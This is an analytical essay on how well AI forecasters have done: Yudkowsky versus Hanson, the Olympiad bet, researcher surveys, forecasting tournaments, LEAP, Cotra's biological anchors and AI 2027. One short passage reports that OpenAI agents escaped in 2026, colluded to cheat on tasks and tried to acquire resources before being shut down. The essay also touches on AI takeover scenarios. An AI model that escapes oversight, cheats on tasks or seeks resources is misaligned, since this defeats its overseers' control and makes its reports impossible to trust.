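Garfinkel called the examples on his list "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He had not read all the works he described, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would need to correct something. After the discussion, he wrote that he should either have defended his conclusion about deference more fully or left it out. He stood by the narrower claim that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The two clear failures both date from around the time Yudkowsky was twenty, so they are weak evidence of a lifelong habit. The case that the habit continued depends mostly on the debate with Hanson.

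### Does overconfidence matter if people can correct for it?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that anyone who does original work in a new field will have a mixed track record, and that people with cleaner records had mostly never made a big claim. Ngo also thought that effective altruists' large shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was strong evidence in Yudkowsky's favour.

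Garfinkel replied that being original and being well calibrated are different things. He imagined someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates but kept them much closer to 0% than to 50%. They had moved towards the forecaster's view, but the forecaster had probably still been overconfident. Pioneers may also be early because they believe things more strongly than the evidence supports.

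Some of the field's founding ideas also came from people other than Yudkowsky. In a December 1998 exchange on the Extropians' mailing list, found by a commenter, Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligence choose its own morality, and Nick Bostrom answered with an early version of his orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky changed his mind only later.

Ngo proposed correcting Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence and then giving his whole worldview substantial weight. He thought the exact probabilities rarely affected decisions. Even if Yudkowsky's numbers were twice as high as they should be, that error would be small compared with the other uncertainties in making grants for AI safety.

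Shah disagreed, and used biosecurity as an example. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity is worthwhile only if AI does not wipe out humanity anyway. Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 99.99% must divide the value of that work by 10,000, while someone who puts it at 50% divides it by two. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95%. At 95% the divisor falls to 20, still ten times the divisor at 50%.

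Ngo answered with a calculation about another of Shah's examples, a hypothetical organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Suppose that Yudkowsky is 90% sure of those claims and that everyone else in the field gives them 10%, as Ngo did. A funder who ignores Yudkowsky uses 0.1. Another funder halves Yudkowsky's confidence to correct for his bias, gives the result 30% of the weight, and gives everyone else the remaining 70%:

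0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

The second funder values the organisation about twice as highly as the first, which Ngo considered a small difference. Shah called this a "crazy way" to compare options. The method compares two people's confidence in one project, but a funder needs to know how much better that project is than the alternatives. By the same reasoning, if one person is 70% sure that advocates of deworming programmes are right and another is 50% sure, their valuations can differ by a factor of only 1.4.

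Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear how much weight each funder gives Yudkowsky's estimate. If the second funder gives 30% of the weight to Yudkowsky's reported 99.99% and 70% to Shah's 50%, the chance that humanity survives AI is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 35%. Biosecurity then loses less than a third of the value it had at 50%. If a funder gives Yudkowsky 90% of the weight, the chance falls to about 5%, and biosecurity loses nine-tenths of that value. Extreme probabilities therefore matter much more to people who adopt them almost whole than to people who give substantial weight to other views.

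Shah and Ngo ended up discussing a scheme in which each worldview controls a share of money and time. Shah thought it was reasonable, but pointed out that cutting one person's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would redirect a fifth of all resources. So Garfinkel's question about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves would matter under this scheme too.

### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

In the debate, Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small programming team combines some deep new insights with published science and, in its basement, writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which leads to an intelligence explosion. Hanson asked whether he really meant growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said that this did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that it would take some years of work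 to reach a critical point, followed by an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude (at least a hundredfold) before nanotechnology, and more after it.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for thinking that a few insights might be enough. A person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and he thought the brain did not look very complicated compared with human technology such as an operating system. A small change in brain design seemed to separate humans from chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees are not better than humans at any branch of science. And natural selection, a simple process, had produced the human mind. Garfinkel thought these reasons were far too weak to support such an extreme prediction. A short program might match a human mind but still need a huge amount of computing power to learn what a human knows.

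Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", the large store of knowledge a mind needs. He expected intelligence to come from many separate tools, which many organisations would gradually improve, so that no single project would suddenly get far ahead. He praised CYC, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

Both men later interpreted AI progress as support for their own side. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go without studying human games and beat earlier versions that had studied them. Yudkowsky argued that a simple design had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary. Hanson answered that computer scientists had long been building simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. He thought one more such tool was little evidence about how many tools a machine would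 need to do everything people can. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that events had turned out closer to his view than to Hanson's.

By December 2026 there was much more evidence:

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Hanson in 2008 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | A few deep insights, with little computing power | Computing power and content | Favours Hanson |
| What does the system look like? | A simple, general design | Many specialised parts | Favours Yudkowsky |
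| Where does its knowledge come from? | Mostly its own learning | Partly hand-entered facts, as in CYC | Favours Yudkowsky, though the learning takes vast amounts of human writing |
| Who gets there? | One small team, far ahead of the rest | Many competing organisations | Favours Hanson so far |
| How sudden is the takeoff? | Very sudden | Much more gradual | Undecided |

The first row is the clearest case. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of recent progress: pretraining (learning from huge amounts of data), reinforcement learning (practising tasks for reward), test-time compute (giving a model longer to work on an answer) and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps). The first three use far more computing power than any team could fit in a basement.

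AI also began to affect the world well before any intelligence explosion, which fits poorly with the basement scenario. Yudkowsky himself recounts some of the evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which describes how AI agents became able to automate hours-long software tasks in 2025 and how Anthropic had reached the hacking ability of a nation state by March 2026.

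Hanson's record has serious faults too. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a comment on Garfinkel's post that modern AI looks much more like what Yudkowsky expected, because researchers can write a very general model in a few dozen lines of code and it replaces the separate methods of whole fields. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson had been too keen on CYC and on building AI from many modules. Paul Christiano thought events had favoured Hanson on how continuous progress would be and how widely it would spread, but Hanson's predictions of when AI would arrive looked bad to him.

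Hanson has so far done better than Yudkowsky on the main question, whether one project would suddenly pull far ahead, though the real test will come only when AI can improve itself without much human help. Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power is harder to excuse, because he was confident about how people would build the first such system, and AI development has already gone differently.

### The Mathematical Olympiad wager

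In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find something to bet on. They disagreed deeply about takeoff, but a bet was hard to find because both expected existing trends to continue in the short term. Christiano gave a 25% chance that, before 2045, automation would bring four consecutive years of economic growth above 10%. Yudkowsky thought the world would probably end before any such boom, in which case he would win the bet but be unable to collect.

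They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the terms. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for the gold. They staked reputation instead of money, which Christiano measured in bits:

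If an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If no AI wins gold: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ ⅛ bit to Christiano

One bit means that someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano endorsed that adjustment, then withdrew it after a commenter objected that it was far too large for a question neither man had studied closely.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI tested its model under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result. Both models failed on the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky had not given a probability that an AI would solve it.

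Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Christiano's, but it still gave the outcome that occurred only a 16% chance. His Brier score was 0.71, compared with 0.85 for Christiano and 0.25 for a forecast of 50% (lower is better). One commenter in 2022 gave 30%, and another thought that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. But even specialists could be too cautious. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's winning model, recalled thinking when he joined the company that gold was "really unlikely in 2025".

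Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. If one of the five had been somewhat harder, the same models might have won silver and Christiano would have won the bet. He would probably not have been right for much longer, given how far AI had advanced in mathematics by late 2026.

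Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very sudden one, from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change is a real concession to Yudkowsky's picture of the future. But Christiano also said the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete, because few people had been working on AI for proving theorems. The wager had no bearing on whether AI would be dangerous.

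Yudkowsky has also claimed successes that nobody can score. Commenters on Garfinkel's post discussed Yudkowsky's suggestion that he was about six years ahead of Metaculus, a website that collects and grades forecasts. He had not published forecasts that would let anyone check this, so critics refused to count such claims as a track record. One of his defenders answered that the same critics had welcomed Garfinkel's list of failures, most of which nobody could score either. The defender was right to ask for one standard. Counting unscored claims means also counting Yudkowsky's early judgement that AI would be important, and excluding them leaves only the Olympiad wager and a few early dates.

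### Predicting the outcome without the date

Yudkowsky now mostly avoids predicting dates. In a passage that a commenter quoted against him, he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and said he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the timing. They predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, but they do not say when anyone will build one.

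This can be a reasonable position. A spectator can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without knowing how many moves the game will take. This view also fits Yudkowsky's record, since his early dates were among his worst predictions. But it makes his main forecast almost impossible to grade, because no number of years without a superintelligence would count against it.

The confidence must therefore come from the argument, and reviewers disagreed about whether the argument supports it. According to Lawfare's review, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares do not fully explain some of their premises. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took their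 foresight more seriously. In a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he had failed "to see as far ahead as they did" and that the least he could do was update his views.

Some steps in Yudkowsky's argument are becoming testable. He and his colleagues describe how OpenAI's escaped agents worked together to cheat on tasks in the summer of 2026 and tried to acquire resources. Yudkowsky had long warned that AI systems with very different goals would seek resources, and this looks like an early example. The incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of his forecast, because OpenAI was able to shut the agents down.

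## How well have expert surveys and forecasting tournaments predicted recent AI progress?

Large groups of forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The biggest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Forecasts made only a year ahead did better, and most groups were right that AI would not yet have much effect on economic growth or employment.

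### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15% replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would not be much more likely to reply. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than others and expected human-level machines sooner, so a fully representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

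Each survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Others first estimated when machines could take over particular occupations, and then when they could take over all occupations. The table shows the years by which the combined answers put the chance at 50%.

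| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the forecast dates for the two were 77 years apart in 2016 and 69 years apart in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to the fact that full automation also requires companies to put the machines to use, but the question asked only when machines "could be built" to do the work. The blogger Scott Alexander argued more simply in *Through a Glass Darkly* that most respondents had never thought about the matter and made up an answer on the spot. Many of them worked on narrow problems such as computer vision or robot arms.

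Smaller changes in wording mattered too. In 2016, when AI Impacts asked when AI would have a 50% chance of passing a certain image recognition test, the median answer was 2020, but when it asked for the chance that AI would pass by 2026, the answer was still 50%. The published dates also depend on the analysts. Each respondent gives three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Analysts must then choose how to draw a curve through each person's points and how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

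Experts' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved between 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that it then came forward by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023, and that the date for full automation came forward by 48. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A large change after surprising news can be reasonable, but this one suggests that earlier respondents had not taken much account of where language models were heading. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results of the December 2024 survey, published in 2026, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

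Nobody can grade the predicted dates for human-level AI yet, but the surveys also covered 32 smaller milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school history essay. Alexander graded these in 2023 and found that the 2016 panel had put six milestones too early, six too late, and the history essay in exactly the right year. AI still could not beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which was the only result outside the range the panel was 90% sure of.

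The 2022 panel did much worse on the same questions. Nine milestones arrived earlier than its median dates, eight of them outside its 90% range. Some had happened before the survey. For example, the panel expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. Respondents might have suspected a trick in a question about something already done, so Alexander also checked five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The panel had expected them to take between four and ten years.

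Alexander's grading was rough. When he graded the 2016 answers, he counted two milestones as achieved (transcribing accented speech and reconstructing a scene from video), but he did not count them when he graded the 2022 answers. This inconsistency is too small to explain the difference between the panels.

His praise for the 2016 panel now needs correcting, because in 2023 he could not yet test its longer-range forecasts. That panel did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal until 2066. The 2022 panel moved the date to 2037, which was much closer but still about a decade late.

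Respondents to the December 2024 survey predicted when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize. Their median answer, about 2054, was 28 years too late. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd recounts that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

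### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers usually have no training in forecasting. Superforecasters earned that name by predicting accurately in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions, but many know little about machine learning.

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in an early test. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest asking them to predict what the best AI models would score on benchmarks in June 2022. The blog Planned Obsolescence compared their answers with the results. On MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems, the best score at the start of 2021 was about 7%. The superforecasters expected 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored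 68%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower than theirs.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, was a much larger comparison, with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and most of the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, with dates ranging from a couple of years ahead to 2100. They also discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade one another, because the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views would move closer together.

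By 2025, 38 of the short-run questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
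| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' estimate for Olympiad gold was close to Paul Christiano's in his wager with Eliezer Yudkowsky, while the superforecasters nearly ruled it out.

Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between an average participant and one at the 57th percentile, and chance could explain a gap that small. Superforecasters partly offset their worse forecasts on AI with better ones on climate technology. They expected less change than experts did in both fields, and green technology advanced more slowly than either group expected. For example, superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable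 electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, experts predicted $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. Participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

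Persuasion may have made at least one AI forecast worse. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million, which leading companies have already exceeded. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post found that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after the discussions.

A more important question will be resolved in 2030, when the organisers will ask whether Nick Bostrom agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would, and experts gave a 9% chance.

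### One-year forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict where AI would stand by the end of the year. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, reviewed the answers from the 421 participants. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their views were therefore much closer to the AI safety community's than those of respondents to AI Impacts' surveys were.

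| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

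Two of the medians were almost exactly right, and one was somewhat too high. Epoch AI called Cybench the only clear miss, since the forecast was 20 points too low. The OSWorld forecast was fairly close when the review was first written, but a later correction to the score widened the error to nearly 13 points. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny. Others had judged the tasks to be hard without looking at how fast scores were rising.

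The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because of the survey's timing. The best score had been 2% until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the best score had passed the median pre-announcement forecast by the end of 2024, a year before the forecast's deadline. People who answered after the announcement had a much better starting point because they could take o3's score into account.

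The same forecasters did worse at predicting outcomes other than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the true baseline of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

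Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later.

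### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to collect monthly forecasts from the same people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the same questions.

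The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, the most confident quarter gave 81% and the least confident quarter gave 30%. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in 2026, probably much sooner than the median expert had expected. Spread evenly over the 15 years from 2026 to 2040, a 60% chance comes to about 6% a year:

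1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

Most people would have put less of the chance in the first year and more in the later ones. In June 2026, three months before the solution, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the question requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review, which can take years.

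LEAP's first report misstated what its experts had predicted. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and Wladawsky-Berger repeated the claim. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers criticized it, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

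In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the time horizon of AI models, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. At a success rate of 80%, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

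Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives the panel's dates for AGI. LEAP counts a system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at about the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. They were much more doubtful than experts about AI in 2022, but that difference had largely gone by 2026.

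### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, compared the main groups in October 2026. He included his own forecasts, which were more bullish than most.

| Question | What others expected | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below 23% on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
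| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | About 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 7% chance by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |
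| Effect on GDP and employment by now | No large effect | No large effect | No large effect |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events ran a little behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. His revenue forecast is the only one in the table that he thought might turn out too high.

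These misses are not independent, because better models raise scores in both mathematics and programming and also attract customers. A single surprise about the speed of progress could therefore account for most of the misses in the table. All the results also come from about 18 months in which progress was unusually fast. They are strong evidence that forecasters misjudged this period, but weaker evidence that they will misjudge the next one in the same direction.

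Forecasters deserve some credit for predicting no large effect on GDP or employment, since someone who had foreseen the benchmark scores might also have expected an economic upheaval. But the no-change rule would have given the same prediction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains more detailed forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public, which should allow a harder test.

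### Why most of the errors ran towards slowness

One cause is a habit of predicting the same wait whatever the year. Alexander called this Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who had teased AI enthusiasts about their thirty-year promises. If people always say a moderately hard task is six years away, they will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. Between those two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the shift that the habit alone would produce. Six years happened to be about right for many tasks in 2016, so the habit did little harm then. By 2022, some of the same tasks were months away, and predicting another six years was badly wrong.

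Forecasters also misread the trends. Todd wrote that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued. He had also failed to appreciate that low benchmark scores tend to multiply. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same proportional growth would later take it from 10% to 20%, not 12%. Someone who adds percentage points will forecast too little progress until the score gets near the top, where growth has to level off.

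For mathematics, some forecasters relied on the rate at which people had solved open problems. Mathematicians had settled only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 25 years, which suggested a long wait for the next. That reasoning works while the people and methods stay much the same, but it failed once AI systems could do the work. Todd made the different mistake of thinking there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

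Forecasters overestimated some things. Robotics and video games progressed more slowly than researchers predicted in the 2016 survey, while language and programming progressed faster. Later groups overestimated green technology, public concern about AI and scores on SWE-bench Verified. Many of the overestimated areas depend on machinery, construction or public opinion, which better language models do not quickly change. That explanation does not fit video games or SWE-bench Verified, or revenue, which depends on customers but grew faster than almost anyone predicted.

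Some forecasters have corrected their errors. In mid-2022, Steinhardt made new one-year predictions for MATH and MMLU, and Planned Obsolescence reports that the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his ranges, close to the middle of both. Todd thought his forecasts improved after he fixed his two mistakes at the end of 2025. Simply expecting everything to go faster would be a poor correction. For SWE-bench Verified, some people predicted a score near 90% because they thought benchmark scores quickly approach the maximum once they start to climb, but the best model reached only 81%.

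## How well have AI safety forecasters, company leaders and sceptics done?

AI safety forecasters who published dates have made large errors in both directions. A 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra put transformative AI around 2050, which now looks far too late, while *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred over at least its first sixteen months. Company leaders' predictions have also been somewhat early. Ed Zitron, probably the most widely cited sceptic, has done much worse than any of them. Other sceptics have mixed records, partly because they rarely said what would prove them wrong.

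### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wrote her report at Open Philanthropy, and Dan Luu criticised its estimate of future computing prices. She compared how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with how much developers would be able to use in each future year. The forecast date is the first year when developers would be able to use enough.

Nobody knew the first amount, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and increased it according to how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted all the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, most of it in nematode worms. She gave each guess a weight and averaged them. For the second amount she estimated "effective compute", which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of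 the algorithms that use it. If effective compute grows steadily, the wait is:

Years = log(computation needed ÷ computation available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Scott Alexander traced the error to the growth factor in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He used a 2025 check by John Crox, who compared real data with the assumptions in Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it.

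| Yearly growth | Assumed | Measured, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Alexander put the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At 3.6 times a year, closing it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7 times a year it takes under 12 years. Correcting only the algorithms brings the wait down to 13 years, so that one number accounts for most of the error. (Cotra's own median was later than 22 years because her model is more complicated and growth in spending slows down in it.)

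Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she suspected that researchers make faster progress on narrow benchmarks than on general ability. Later work found that algorithms can improve ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the 2012 benchmark was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

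Her forecast was precise, but it looks about twenty years too late. She put the chance of arrival by the date that was the median forecast in early 2026 at less than 10%. She was right, though, that AI would improve mainly through greater computing power. Because she published her assumptions, Crox could find the faulty one. With the measured growth rates, Davidson's version gives a median of 2030 instead of 2043.

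*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* gives Cotra less credit, arguing that averaging guesses helps only if each has some connection to the true answer, and that the brain activity of worms has none. Alexander had already pointed out that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised the possibility, which is harder to rule out, that social pressure may have fixed the conclusion in advance. If so, a better figure for algorithms would only have led to an offsetting change elsewhere in the model.

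Eliezer Yudkowsky objected at the time that the method could not work. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because if existing techniques would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first. He was right about the direction, but he gave no date of his own, so he would have looked equally right if AI had arrived in 2025 or 2045.

### Kokotajlo's first scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of what he expected. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists the earlier forecast's main successes: models that write out their reasoning, gains from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million.

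They add that he got many things wrong. He expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts in 2025, but in 2022 Meta announced a program that played at roughly that level. He also predicted a large role for AI propaganda, which an *AI 2027* author has since admitted has been less effective than feared.

The story has no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it, and a list of successes compiled by its author and his colleagues is likely to be too favourable. The story's record is still one of the better ones in the field, because its successful predictions were specific and in 2021 few people expected them to come true.

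### The mode and the median in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI to speed up its own research. OpenBrain automates coding around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, one where companies keep racing and one where they slow down. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that he and his colleagues wanted to work it out. They said they were aiming for accurate predictions, but the computer scientist Ben Recht objects that such scenarios are plans.

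Many readers took the title as the date by which the authors expected superintelligence. In fact 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and their medians, the even-odds dates, were later. The mode and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example:

A hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and leaves 45% for later years or never. The modal (most likely) year is 2027, but the median is in 2029, because the total probability is 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029.

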